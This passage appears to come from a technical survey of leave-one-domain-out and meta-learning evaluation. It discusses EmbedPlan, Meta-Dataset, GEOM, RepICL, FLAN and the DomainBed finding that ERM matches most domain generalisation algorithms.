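On this estimate, EmbedPlan does much worse on a new domain than a rule that ignores the action. Even the successful transfer from Ferry to Logistics, at 22.3%, is far below the rule's 98.2%. A likely reason is that the network compresses each embedding to 128 numbers. It learns to keep whatever distinguishes states in the training domains, and may discard what distinguishes them in the new one. The untrained network is a weak comparison for the same reason, since its random weights scramble information that the no-change baseline can use.

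Shlomi and colleagues also ran two controls, both on new problems in familiar domains, to check that the scoring did not leak the answers. One replaced each state's embedding with random numbers and scored 4.8%, close to chance. The other removed the current state from the description, leaving only the problem and its goal. Every state in a problem then had the same embedding, so all 128 candidates tied. Shlomi and colleagues counted ties as failures, so this control scored 0%. Counting them as successes would have given it 100%, even though its embeddings contained no information about the current state.

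The scores on new problems are also less certain than they look. Each domain has between five and ten problems, so its test set contains only one or two. In the three domains used for the controls, two of the three random seeds held out the same problems. Those two runs differed by 1.5 points, which measures the randomness of training. The run with different held-out problems differed from them by 11 points.

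### Whether the task or the representation is to blame

A learner can fail on held-out data because the task can't be done from the training data, or because its inputs are in a form that makes the pattern hard to learn. To separate these explanations, Shlomi and colleagues changed how they represented each state in new Ferry, Logistics and Goldminer problems, while keeping the network, the training data and the candidates fixed.

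EmbedPlan scored 56.8% with language-model embeddings and 79.4% with counts of the three- to five-character sequences in the same text. The benchmark generates its descriptions from fixed templates, so an action changes only a few phrases, and character counts record those changes directly. An embedding summarises the whole description, including a long passage about the problem and its goal, so an action barely changes it. With BGE-M3, a smaller encoder, embeddings of consecutive states had a cosine similarity between 0.997 and 0.999, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Listing the same facts in a different order moved the embedding 13% further than carrying out an action did.

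Another method, which does not use the network, takes each state as a list of symbolic facts and records which facts each kind of action adds and removes. It then replaces the names of particular objects with placeholders, so a rule learned from picking up block A applies to any block. This method scored 99.8% on the new problems. The training problems therefore contained almost everything needed to solve them, and the network's failure on them came mainly from the representation.

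This argument does not extend to new domains. The symbolic method has no rule for an action it has never seen, so it makes no prediction and scores zero. The character counts might do better than embeddings on a new domain, but Shlomi and colleagues tested them only on familiar ones. The character counts may also lose their advantage when people describe states in their own words instead of following a template.

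Some evidence suggests that next states in a new domain can be predicted from text. Shlomi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same 128 candidates as in the random-split test and asked it to pick the next state, without training it on any transitions. It chose correctly 44% of the time on Ferry and 92% on Logistics. EmbedPlan, after training on the eight other domains, ranked the true state first 1.8% of the time on Ferry and 3.3% on Logistics. GPT-5.4's pretraining data may have included these domains, since they are standard test cases in planning research, so this comparison does not show how well a learner could do on an entirely new domain.

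Shlomi and colleagues suggest two causes for the failure on unseen domains and say that their experiments do not separate them. One is that the embeddings group states by wording. Plots of the embeddings show a separate cluster for each domain and no sign that picking up a block and loading a car onto a ferry have a similar structure. The other is that the network learns distinctions that are useful only within a domain. Part of its training rewards it for telling apart the effects of different actions on the same state. This part raised Hit@5 on new problems from 35.3% to 54.6%, but learning exactly how two Ferry actions differ may be useless in Blocksworld. Repeating the LODO test without this part of the training, and again with character counts instead of embeddings, would show how much each cause matters.

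### Adding domains without adding data

Moving from one training domain to eight raised EmbedPlan's score on unseen domains from 6.6% to 9.2%. It also increased the training data about eightfold on average, so the gain could come from more variety or more data. Many comparisons have this problem. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) trained image classifiers on one, two or three domains from PACS and two similar benchmarks. Adding domains usually reduced the gap between error on the held-out domain and error on the training domains, but it also added images. The gap can also shrink because training error rises, even if error on the held-out domain does not improve.

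*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* avoids the first problem by fixing the total number of training examples. In its test, Rotated-Colored MNIST, a model must tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The domains differ in how far the digits are rotated and in how their colour is linked to the label, with a perfect match in some domains, a weaker link in some and a reversed link in others. The held-out domain has upright digits whose colour is unrelated to the label, so a model that relies on colour does no better than chance. As in the coloured-digit test by Wang, Wu and Zhang, random flips of a quarter of the labels cap the expected accuracy at 75%.

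The number of training domains rises from 3 to 17 while the total number of examples stays the same, so each domain contributes fewer examples as more domains are added. The experiment draws several random sets of domains for each number and trains three times on each set. It compares CORAL, a method that makes the statistics of a model's internal features similar across all training domains, with the paper's own method, MESSI, which matches features only within groups of domains that the model learns to select.

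| Training domains | CORAL, weakest matching (%) | CORAL, strongest matching (%) | MESSI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.84 | 50.79 | 50.79 |
| 5 | 50.79 | 50.79 | 57.14 |
| 7 | 68.45 | 59.95 | 74.00 |
| 9 | 71.96 | 64.89 | 75.31 |
| 11 | 70.44 | 67.69 | 74.80 |
| 13 | 71.00 | 66.17 | 74.10 |
| 15 | 70.20 | 62.81 | 74.99 |
| 17 | 69.38 | 59.78 | 73.45 |

With three domains, every method scores at chance. The score of 50.79 recurs across methods, as would happen if the models all judged by colour alone or gave every digit the same label. With nine domains and the same total amount of data, MESSI reaches the 75% ceiling and the weakest form of CORAL comes within about 3 points of it. The likely reason, as in Wang, Wu and Zhang's test, is that the different links between colour and label tend to cancel out over more domains.

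Beyond nine domains, the scores level off or fall. According to the paper, this happens because matching features across more domains removes information that is useful in only some of them. The fall is larger when the matching is stronger. Between its peak and 17 domains, CORAL loses 2.58 points with the weakest matching and 7.91 with the strongest. Part of the 2.58-point drop may be due to chance, because the peak is the highest of eight noisy scores.

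The experiment did not include plain ERM, so it is unclear whether the fall would happen without any matching. In Wang, Wu and Zhang's test, ERM was still improving between 10 and 192 domains. Another possible cause of the fall is that each domain eventually supplies too few examples. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* derives a minimum size for each training domain, which falls as the number of domains rises, but only down to a fixed level. The training budget is not stated, so how close the 17-domain runs came to that level can't be determined.

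Digits with artificial colours are very different from real data, but studies of robots also find that variety matters more than quantity. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) measured how often robots navigated successfully in places absent from their training data. Robots succeeded more often when the same amount of training data came from more locations. Collecting more data from the same locations had a negligible effect.

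*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found a similar pattern when robots learned tasks from human demonstrations. Adding environments and objects helped more than adding demonstrations of each one. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reports that, in that work, the gains from extra demonstrations levelled off at about 50 per environment-object pair, and the score for pouring water rose from 0.14 with one training environment to 0.74 with sixteen. *HubEgo-100K* also describes an experiment that varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of samples fixed. Performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations, and the model trained on 104 came close to one trained on the test homes.

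*EgoVerse* (2026), which uses video of people doing tasks, increased the number of training scenes from 1 to 16 with the same demonstrators. Predictions in unseen scenes improved with more scenes at each amount of training data. The study measured error in predicting movements, and lower error may not translate directly into a robot's success at a task.

Varied training data helps most when it varies in the same way as the test. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared training on one object in many scenes with training on many objects in one scene each. With eight training tasks in both cases, varying the scenes gave a 6.6-point advantage on unseen scenes, and varying the objects gave a 9.4-point advantage on unseen objects. Adding scenes for a single object raised success in unseen scenes by 31 to 36.5 points, depending on the training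 method. On unseen objects, both methods fell below the robot's performance before the extra training, and only one recovered as more scenes were added. A LODO test that treated each scene as a domain would have shown the improvement in unseen scenes but not the decline on unseen objects.

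## Meta-learning tests that hold out a whole dataset

In the previous section's experiments, the learner received no examples from the held-out domain. In meta-learning tests, it first receives a small labelled support set from the held-out dataset, so the categories in that dataset can all be new to it. For example, a learner trained only on animals, textures and handwriting can be tested on traffic signs.

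### One episode, from sampling to score

A support set and its query set together form an episode. Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Dataset*, a benchmark of ten image collections, built each episode in these steps:

1. Pick one dataset, say Traffic Signs, to supply all the images.
2. Draw a number of classes between 5 and 50 (or as many as the dataset has), then draw that many classes.
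3. Set aside an equal number of images from each class, at most 10, as the query set.
4. Draw a support set of up to 500 images from the rest. Common classes get more images than rare ones, and every class gets at least one.
5. Give the learner the labelled support images and the unlabelled query images, and record the percentage of query images that it classifies correctly.

A dataset's score is the average over many episodes, typically 600. Meta-Dataset episodes vary in their number of classes, so a score has no single chance level. Chance is 20% in an episode with 5 classes and 2% in one with 50. Many other tests avoid this problem by giving every episode five classes with five labelled images each, a format called 5-way 5-shot.

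To meta-train a learner, the researcher draws episodes from the training datasets and adjusts the learner's weights after each one to reduce its errors on the query set. To meta-test it, the researcher stops these adjustments and draws episodes from the excluded dataset. The learner can still adapt to each support set, but it starts every episode from the same state. (MLDG, an algorithm for domain generalisation, rehearses in a similar way by holding out some of its own training domains at each step.)

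### Prototypical networks and fine-tuning

A prototypical network turns each image x into an embedding g(x). For each class k in the episode it averages the embeddings of the support images, which gives a prototype c_k. It then classifies a query image by its distance from each prototype:

p(class k | x) = exp(−‖g(x) − c_k‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖g(x) − cⱼ‖²)

Suppose an episode has two classes, and a query image lies at a squared distance of 1 from one prototype and 2 from the other. The nearer class gets a probability of e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or 73%. If that class is correct, meta-training changes the weights of g to raise the probability. During meta-testing g stays fixed, so the network adapts to a new dataset only by computing new prototypes. If g maps two kinds of traffic sign to almost the same points, no choice of prototypes will separate them.

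Fine-tuning uses episodes only at test time. The researcher trains an ordinary classifier on all the training classes and discards its last layer. For each test episode, the researcher trains a new last layer on the support set, and may adjust the rest of the network too. Fine-tuning can therefore learn new distinctions, but it needs enough labelled images. In tests by Triantafillou and colleagues, prototypical networks did better with very few images per class, and fine-tuning improved faster as the number of images rose.

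They also introduced Proto-MAML, which combines prototypical networks with MAML. A prototypical network classifies embeddings the same way as a linear layer with weights 2c_k and bias −‖c_k‖², where c_k is the prototype of class k. Proto-MAML starts from that layer and trains it, along with the embedding network, for a few steps on the support set.

### Adding training datasets in Meta-Dataset

Eight of the ten datasets in Meta-Dataset supply training classes: ImageNet, Omniglot (handwritten characters), Quick Draw (sketches), and collections of aircraft, birds, textures, fungi and flowers. About 70% of the classes in each are for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Triantafillou and colleagues reserved the other two datasets, Traffic Signs and MSCOCO (photographs of everyday objects), for testing only, and the same two are always held out. The benchmark therefore tests models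 on new classes from the training datasets as well as classes from datasets not used in training.

Triantafillou and colleagues trained each of seven methods twice, once on ImageNet alone and once on all eight datasets. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Test dataset | Did its other classes join the training? | Prototypical network: ImageNet only | Prototypical network: all eight | Fine-tuning: ImageNet only | Fine-tuning: all eight |
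|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | Yes | 60.0 | 79.6 | 60.9 | 71.1 |
| Aircraft | Yes | 53.1 | 71.1 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Quick Draw | Yes | 49.0 | 64.9 | 42.6 | 47.1 |
| Birds | Yes | 68.8 | 67.0 | 57.3 | 59.8 |
| Traffic Signs | No | 47.1 | 46.5 | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| MSCOCO | No | 41.0 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 35.2 |

The prototypical network's average over all ten datasets rose from 56.1% to 60.6% when it trained on all eight training datasets. The whole gain came from those eight, so it does not show better generalisation to new datasets. The network's average on the eight rose from 59.1% to 64.9%, while its average on the two reserved datasets fell from 44.1% to 43.2%.

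Results for other methods were more mixed. On Traffic Signs, three became more accurate with more training datasets: Matching Networks, which weights the support labels by similarity to the query (47.8% to 55.6%), Relation Networks, which learns how to compare a query with each class (33.7% to 37.5%), and Proto-MAML (48.8% to 52.4%). MAML's accuracy fell from 50.9% to 42.9%. On MSCOCO, every method lost accuracy except fine-tuning, which gained 0.3 points.

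The comparison also changed the mix of training data. The meta-learners drew each training episode from a dataset chosen uniformly at random, so ImageNet supplied every episode when it was the only training dataset and about an eighth of them when there were several. Their scores on new ImageNet classes fell with the mixed training, from 50.5% to 44.5% for the prototypical network. MSCOCO consists of similar photographs, so the losses there may come from having less ImageNet training, just as EmbedPlan did worse on Logistics when Ferry was a small part of its training mixture.

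Fine-tuning beat every meta-learner on Traffic Signs by at least 11 points, whichever datasets it trained on. A likely reason is that it could learn from the support set how to tell the signs apart, which mattered more than the choice of training datasets.

Triantafillou and colleagues also tested whether training on episodes, or meta-training, helped. As a control, they trained a network as an ordinary classifier and then used it at test time like a prototypical network, a Matching Network or Proto-MAML. Meta-training usually did slightly better than the control when ImageNet was the only training set, but this advantage often disappeared when they trained on all eight datasets, and meta-training sometimes did worse.

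### Large pretrained networks against meta-learners

*A Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark to Compare Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches* (Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) compares meta-learners with transfer learning, which pretrains a network on a large dataset and then fine-tunes it on each new task. Its benchmark, VTAB+MD, combines Meta-Dataset with VTAB, a set of tasks that includes classifying satellite images, tissue samples and computer-generated scenes. Each VTAB task has 1,000 labelled examples, and learners may not train on any of the VTAB datasets beforehand.

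Joining the benchmarks required changes to keep the test data unseen. Both contained the same flower and texture datasets, so Dumoulin and colleagues removed flowers from the Meta-Dataset part and textures from the VTAB part. They also used ImageNet only for training, because most transfer learning starts from it.

Big Transfer (BiT) was the best transfer method. When pretrained on ImageNet alone, it beat the other methods trained on ImageNet by at least 3.5 points on the Meta-Dataset tasks and 10.4 points on VTAB. When pretrained on JFT, a collection of 300 million images, it beat methods trained on all the Meta-Dataset training sources by at least 7.8 points on the Meta-Dataset tasks and 14.4 points on VTAB.

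Much of BiT's advantage on Meta-Dataset came from using a far larger network than the meta-learners and larger images than most of them. Dumoulin and colleagues also tested a small version of BiT, with an 18-layer network and lower-resolution images. It scored lower than the best meta-learners, CrossTransformers and SUR, on Meta-Dataset, but higher than both on VTAB, whose tasks are further from the meta-learners' training data. SUR, which was trained on several datasets, also did worse on VTAB than CrossTransformers, which was trained on ImageNet alone.

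Even after pretraining on 300 million images, BiT did worse than competing methods on Omniglot and Quick Draw, whose images look nothing like photographs. SUR did well on both datasets, probably because some of its feature extractors had trained on other classes from them. BiT's accuracy on Traffic Signs fell as the pretraining set grew.

A further experiment showed that BiT's scores depended on the content of its pretraining data. Removing the JFT images that duplicated test images, about 0.002% of the dataset, made a negligible difference. Removing every class related to aircraft, birds or fungi, about 3% of the dataset, sharply reduced accuracy on Aircraft and Birds. This overlap in classes is a form of pretraining leakage that a search for duplicate images cannot detect.

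Since then, many researchers have dropped meta-training. Xu, Frank and Holmes (2025), in *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification*, start from networks pretrained on ImageNet and adapt to each test episode using only its support set. They test on an extended Meta-Dataset with 17 test datasets, none of them ImageNet. Methods that modify the network during adaptation have generally given the strongest results in this setting. Xu and colleagues' method leaves the network unchanged, as someone using a model through an online service would have to. It combines features from several layers and gives more weight to the support images most relevant to the query. Its accuracy was similar to or higher than that of the leading methods that insert small trainable parts into the network, and it needed much less computation.

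This design has no folds to rotate, because it uses one pretrained network for every test dataset. The results therefore measure how useful ImageNet features are on each dataset, not how well a learner generalises from the other 16.

### GEOM: ten domains, each left out in turn

In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) held out each domain in turn. They used Meta-Album, a collection of 30 image datasets, with three from each of ten domains, including large animals, plant diseases, vehicles and OCR (recognising printed characters). In each fold they meta-trained on the 27 datasets from nine domains and tested on the three from the tenth.

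Their system, GEOM, is an in-context learner, so it adapts without changing its weights. A network pretrained on ImageNet first converts each image into an embedding. A transformer then receives 25 labelled support images (five from each of five classes) and one query image as a single sequence, and predicts the query's label, which random guessing would get right 20% of the time.

The table gives GEOM's accuracy on each domain when that domain was left out of meta-training. For comparison, it also gives the accuracy of GEOM meta-trained on ImageNet instead of Meta-Album, and of GEOM meta-trained on about 80% of the classes in all 30 datasets and tested on the remaining classes. Each figure is a percentage averaged over the domain's three datasets.

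| Test domain | Domain left out | Meta-trained on ImageNet | Other classes of the domain in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large animals | 70.9 | 94.9 | 95.9 |
| Small animals | 62.0 | 64.1 | 70.9 |
| Plants | 55.8 | 53.6 | 62.0 |
| Plant diseases | 74.7 | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| Microscopy | 47.2 | 44.5 | 45.5 |
| Remote sensing | 73.5 | 71.7 | 83.7 |
| Vehicles | 45.4 | 52.0 | 65.0 |
| Manufacturing | 72.3 | 82.4 | 87.1 |
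| Human actions | 60.7 | 79.6 | 70.5 |
| OCR | 32.1 | 34.2 | 63.9 |
| Average | 59.5 | 64.2 | 70.9 |

Average accuracy was about 11 points lower when Braccaioli and colleagues left out a whole domain than when they left out only some of its classes. This is a rough estimate, because the two tests used different classes. They tested on all of a domain's classes when it was left out, but on only about a fifth of them, and in some datasets only five classes, when the domain was partly in training. This may explain why accuracy on plant diseases was higher when the whole domain was left out.

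The ImageNet version scores 64.2% against 59.5%, but this may overstate how well it generalises, because ImageNet contains many of the test classes. Braccaioli and colleagues measured the overlap by looking for identical class names, then comparing the remaining names using CLIP, a model that embeds words and images. They counted a pair as overlapping if its similarity was above 0.83. More than half of the classes in the large-animal datasets overlapped with ImageNet, as did a substantial share of those for human actions and remote sensing. The CLIP comparison left out small animals, microscopy and OCR, partly because CLIP could not reliably match the Latin names in the small-animal datasets.

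Large animals and human actions are also the domains where the ImageNet version had its biggest leads, of 24 and 19 points. Without those two, the averages are nearly equal, at 57.9% for GEOM and 58.4% for the ImageNet version.

The overlap also affects GEOM's own scores. Its embedding network was pretrained on ImageNet, so it had already learned to recognise many large animals before the fold that left them out of meta-training. Braccaioli and colleagues replaced that network with CLIP and found a similar ranking of the two versions, but CLIP's pretraining data are much broader than ImageNet. They also describe choosing a checkpoint using validation tasks drawn from every dataset in the collection. If they did this in the left-out folds too, this is oracle selection and the scores are somewhat too high.

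The folds differ in how much training data they have. The three OCR datasets contain 84,600 of the 163,200 images, and GEOM draws its training tasks from datasets in proportion to their size, so more than half of the training tasks in nine of the ten folds are about recognising characters. The fold that leaves out OCR has no such tasks and fewer than half of the images. OCR's low score of 32.1% could come from the smaller training set as well as from the unfamiliar images.

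Braccaioli and colleagues then varied the amount of training data. GEOM averaged 53.3% on left-out domains when trained on one dataset from each of the nine training domains, 56.3% with two and 59.5% with three. To see whether the gain came from more classes or more images, they trained on three sizes of Meta-Album without OCR and tested on six datasets from outside the collection. Increasing the classes from about 20 per dataset to the full set, with 40 images for each class, raised average accuracy from 49.9% to 65.3%. Increasing the images from about 79,000 to 1.4 million, with roughly the same classes, raised it only to 65.6%. As in the robot experiments, adding variety to the training data helped more than adding quantity.

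### RepICL: holding out a dataset, an encoder or a kind of data

In each experiment, GEOM used the same embedding network, or encoder, in meta-training and testing. In practice people replace encoders every few months, and a learner trained on one encoder's embeddings may fail on another's. Liu and colleagues therefore held out encoders as well as datasets. Their benchmark combined 59 datasets of text, images and audio with 62 encoders, which gave 1,218 usable pairs, and they ran 1,000 5-way 5-shot episodes on each pair. Each of the three folds excluded one kind of data from meta-training. Within each fold, they also divided the datasets and encoders of the other two kinds into seen and unseen.

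The table gives the average accuracy over the three folds, in per cent. Logistic regression is again the control.

| What meta-training excluded | Logistic regression | RepICL, one query at a time | RepICL, all queries together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset | 63.6 | 64.7 | 66.9 |
| The encoder | 74.3 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Both | 67.7 | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| The whole kind of data | 68.8 | 69.5 | 71.5 |

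RepICL scored higher on an entirely unseen kind of data than on an unseen dataset of a familiar kind because some sets of test tasks are easier than others. The scores of the control, logistic regression, also differ between the rows, even though it involves no meta-training and so has no unseen data. The contribution of meta-training is RepICL's lead over logistic regression, which is between 0.5 and 1.1 points in all four settings when RepICL classifies one query at a time. The rule RepICL learned therefore carries over to new data, but it adds little to what the support set already provides.

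RepICL's advantage over logistic regression came from difficult queries, the 36% for which a wrong class's prototype was at least as near as the right class's. On these, RepICL scored 27.6% and logistic regression 24.7%. On the rest, logistic regression was slightly ahead, at 92.8% against 92.3%.

RepICL gets its results by converting the embeddings from different encoders into a common form. For each episode, it finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most and rescales the embeddings to have the same spread along each one. When Liu and colleagues kept the rescaling but didn't search for these directions, accuracy fell by about 6 points on unseen datasets and by 9 to 10 points on unseen encoders. Meta-training on only one dataset of each kind of data lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points, which is between a quarter and about 60% of RepICL's lead over logistic regression.

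RepICL gains more, about 2.5 to 3.3 points over logistic regression, when it is given all 50 unlabelled queries of an episode at once and uses them to estimate how the classes are spread. This is a form of domain adaptation, and it suits a user who has a batch of cases to classify. Every query set contained exactly ten examples of each class, so the gain might be smaller on a real batch in which one class is rare.

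In the fold that holds out audio, RepICL's meta-training included no audio tasks, but the encoders that turned the recordings into embeddings had been trained on audio. The fold therefore tests only whether a rule for classifying embeddings transfers to audio embeddings.

### What a support set does to "unseen"

In a meta-learning test, "unseen" means only that the learner received nothing from the dataset before the episode began. The score therefore estimates how well the learner performs after someone has labelled a set number of examples from the new source, such as 25 scans at a new hospital.

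The support set also removes part of the theoretical difficulty. In the Ben-David bound, λ is large when two domains label similar inputs differently. The learner can infer the new domain's labelling from the labelled examples in the support set, so it can do well on an excluded dataset even if that dataset's labels have nothing in common with those of the training datasets.

The result depends on the number of labelled examples. Braccaioli and colleagues repeated their folds with one labelled image per class instead of five. On the first of the large-animal datasets, GEOM's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 55.7%, although meta-training had excluded the same domain in both cases. Meta-Dataset's episodes have up to 500 support images, which may partly explain fine-tuning's large lead on Traffic Signs.

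### Holding out a kind of language task

Language models can receive a written instruction in place of a support set, so a test can hold out a type of task and still tell the model what to do. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) grouped 62 text datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They rewrote every example as an instruction, fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on all the clusters except one, and tested it on the excluded cluster without any worked examples. They trained a separate version of the model, called FLAN, for each cluster they tested.

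They defined an unseen task strictly. To test inference, they excluded the whole cluster of inference datasets from training, because excluding only one would leave others that test nearly the same skill. They also excluded the paraphrase datasets, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is a very similar task.

FLAN beat GPT-3, a larger model without instruction training, on 20 of 25 datasets. It did much better than the same model before instruction training on inference and question answering, but it improved on only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph. Wei and colleagues suggest that an instruction adds little to a task that is already what a language model does in pretraining.

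They also held out the same three clusters throughout and trained on between one and seven others. Average performance on the held-out clusters generally rose as they added clusters and showed no sign of levelling off. They added the clusters with the most datasets first, so the number of datasets rose along with the number of clusters. Instruction training improved performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it for those with 8 billion or fewer.

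Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a collection of datasets about hate speech and abusive language. They also trained nine versions that each left out one of the nine test datasets. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are mostly averages of precision and recall across classes. Across the 17 tasks in the test datasets, the untuned model averaged 50.4, the versions that had not seen the test dataset averaged 56.4, and the version trained on everything averaged 70.3. Training on other datasets therefore helped this small model, but most of the benefit of fine-tuning came from the test dataset's own examples.

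On 6 of the 17 tasks, the model did worse after training on the other datasets than with no fine-tuning. Three of these tasks are to decide whether an abusive message targets someone. The share of training messages that do is 51% in one dataset and 85% and 88% in the other two. A model that has learned how common "yes" is in some datasets will answer "yes" too often or too rarely in another, as in the example of one-class sources.

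This test is less strict than FLAN's because most of the excluded tasks have close equivalents among the remaining datasets. Four do not, and their average score rose from 41.3 to 46.9, about the same gain as for all 17, although one of the four scores fell slightly. Tasks without a near copy in training therefore also benefited on average.

Researchers also run tests of this kind on models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trains on several puzzles of one type and then attempts an excluded puzzle of the same type. In the games category, its accuracy rose from 0% to 3.3%, a measurable but hardly useful gain. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compares transfer between whole domains. Models improved at maths, code and science after training on other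 subjects, but their improvement on logic, simulation and table problems came mainly from training on those problems directly. An average over left-out domains would hide this difference.

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can learn to learn from its own earlier attempts. In one of its seven environments, a model plays ten games in a row, guessing a number between 1 and 1,000 in each. The answer is always one of a few hidden numbers, such as 137 and 793, so a model that notices the pattern can stop searching the whole range. The earlier games serve as a support set, except that the model gathers the examples itself. Mittal and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on whole sequences of games, leaving out one environment at a time, and found that the gains carried over to the held-out one. All seven environments are text games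 from the same suite, so these results are evidence of transfer to another game in a familiar format, and a customer-support task would be a much harder test.

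## What large comparisons of training algorithms found

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of algorithms meant to beat ERM on an unseen domain. Each team had used its own network, settings and method of choosing those settings, so the published scores did not show which algorithms worked. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed, to run the algorithms under identical conditions.

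The DomainBed study has two versions. The first, from July 2020, compared nine algorithms using 45,900 trained networks. The second, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2021, compared 14 algorithms using 58,000. The DomainBed results below come from the 2020 version unless noted otherwise.

### How DomainBed runs a comparison

DomainBed holds out each domain of seven image benchmarks in turn. The 2021 version describes them as follows:

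| Benchmark | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Three different links between a digit's colour and its label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Six angles of rotation | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | Four styles | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures and photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | Four locations of automatic wildlife cameras | 24,788 | 10 |
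| DomainNet | Six styles | 586,575 | 345 |

The benchmarks have 31 domains in total, so each algorithm has 31 folds. As in the PACS example, each algorithm ran with 20 random combinations of settings per fold, and every figure is the mean of three complete repetitions. On all but the two digit benchmarks, every algorithm started from the same ResNet-50 network, pretrained on ImageNet, and trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured pictures. An algorithm's overall score is the average of its seven benchmark scores.

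### What the rival algorithms do

ERM ignores the boundaries between domains. The eight rivals in the 2020 version use them in different ways.

Four of the algorithms try to make a network's internal features look the same in every domain. CORAL matches the features' means and covariances, and MMD matches their distributions using a more general measure of distance. DANN trains a second network to predict which domain an image came from, while the main network learns features that make that prediction difficult. C-DANN does the same separately for each class.

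IRM is meant to learn features for which the same linear classifier is best in every domain. In Colored MNIST, for example, only the best way to use colour changes between domains, so IRM should rely on shape. Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, and Mixup trains on blends of two pictures from different domains, with their labels blended in the same proportion.

The last rival, MLDG, rehearses the test during training. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, designed it by adapting MAML to a setting in which the model gets no examples from the new domain. Suppose sketch is the held-out domain in PACS, so the training domains are art, cartoon and photo. One training step goes like this:

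1. Divide the training domains into a meta-train part, say art and cartoon, and a meta-test part, photo.
2. Compute the loss F on the meta-train part with the current weights Θ, and its gradient F′(Θ).
3. Take a trial step that would reduce this loss, which gives temporary weights Θ′ = Θ − αF′(Θ), where α is the step size.
4. Compute the loss G on the meta-test part with the temporary weights.
5. Go back to Θ and make the real update, in the direction that reduces F(Θ) + βG(Θ − αF′(Θ)), where β sets the importance of the meta-test part.

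The network is given no sketches until training is over. The real update takes more computation than an ordinary one because it requires the gradient of an expression that already contains a gradient.

For a small step, G(Θ − αF′(Θ)) in the extra term is about G(Θ) − αG′(Θ)·F′(Θ). The dot product G′·F′ is large when the same change of weights lowers the loss on both parts. Suppose a network has only two weights, with a gradient of (1, 2) on art and cartoons and (1, −2) on photographs. The dot product is 1 − 4 = −3, so a trial step with α = 0.1 raises the loss on photographs by about 0.3. If both gradients were (1, 0), the dot product would be 1 and the same step would lower the loss on photographs by about 0.1.

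MLDG favors weights at which the loss gradients of the training domains point in similar directions. Ordinary training does not, and it may mainly improve performance on whichever domain is easiest. However, simulating a shift from art and cartoons to photographs during training helps with sketches only if that shift resembles the shift to sketches.

### Why the results changed minds

The table gives each algorithm's average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in per cent, under the three selection rules.

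| Algorithm | Validation on the training domains | LODO cross-validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

With validation on the training domains, CORAL scored 0.2 points higher than ERM, and MLDG scored 0.2 points lower. No other algorithm beat ERM by a full point under any of the three model-selection rules.

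This was a surprise because published results seemed to show steady progress. The earlier PACS results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected rose from 69.2% to 84.5%. MLDG's published result was 70.0%, but it reached 84.8% in DomainBed, where ERM reached 85.7% under the same conditions. Most of the apparent progress could therefore have come from larger networks, stronger augmentation and better tuning. In the 2021 version, replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, more than any algorithm did. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) took it as established that most algorithms do not beat simple baselines, and proposed splitting the error into components to find out why.

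Li and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that ERM on the pooled training domains could outperform many purpose-built methods.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their result does not refute the earlier work, since some of the other algorithms might beat ERM if their designers gave them the same careful treatment. In the 2021 version, they add that a claim like "no algorithm beats ERM" can hold only for a particular set-up, and readers have to judge whether that set-up matters to them. They also point out that most of the other algorithms can approximate ERM. MLDG, for instance, comes close to ordinary training on the meta-train domains when β is near zero. Some near-ties are therefore to be expected.

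It is hard to establish how well an algorithm can perform. For example, RSC, which makes a network learn without the features it relies on most, scored 87.8% on PACS in its original paper but 85.2% in the 2021 version of DomainBed. The original paper may have tuned RSC too favourably, or DomainBed's 20 random hyperparameter settings may have missed the good ones.

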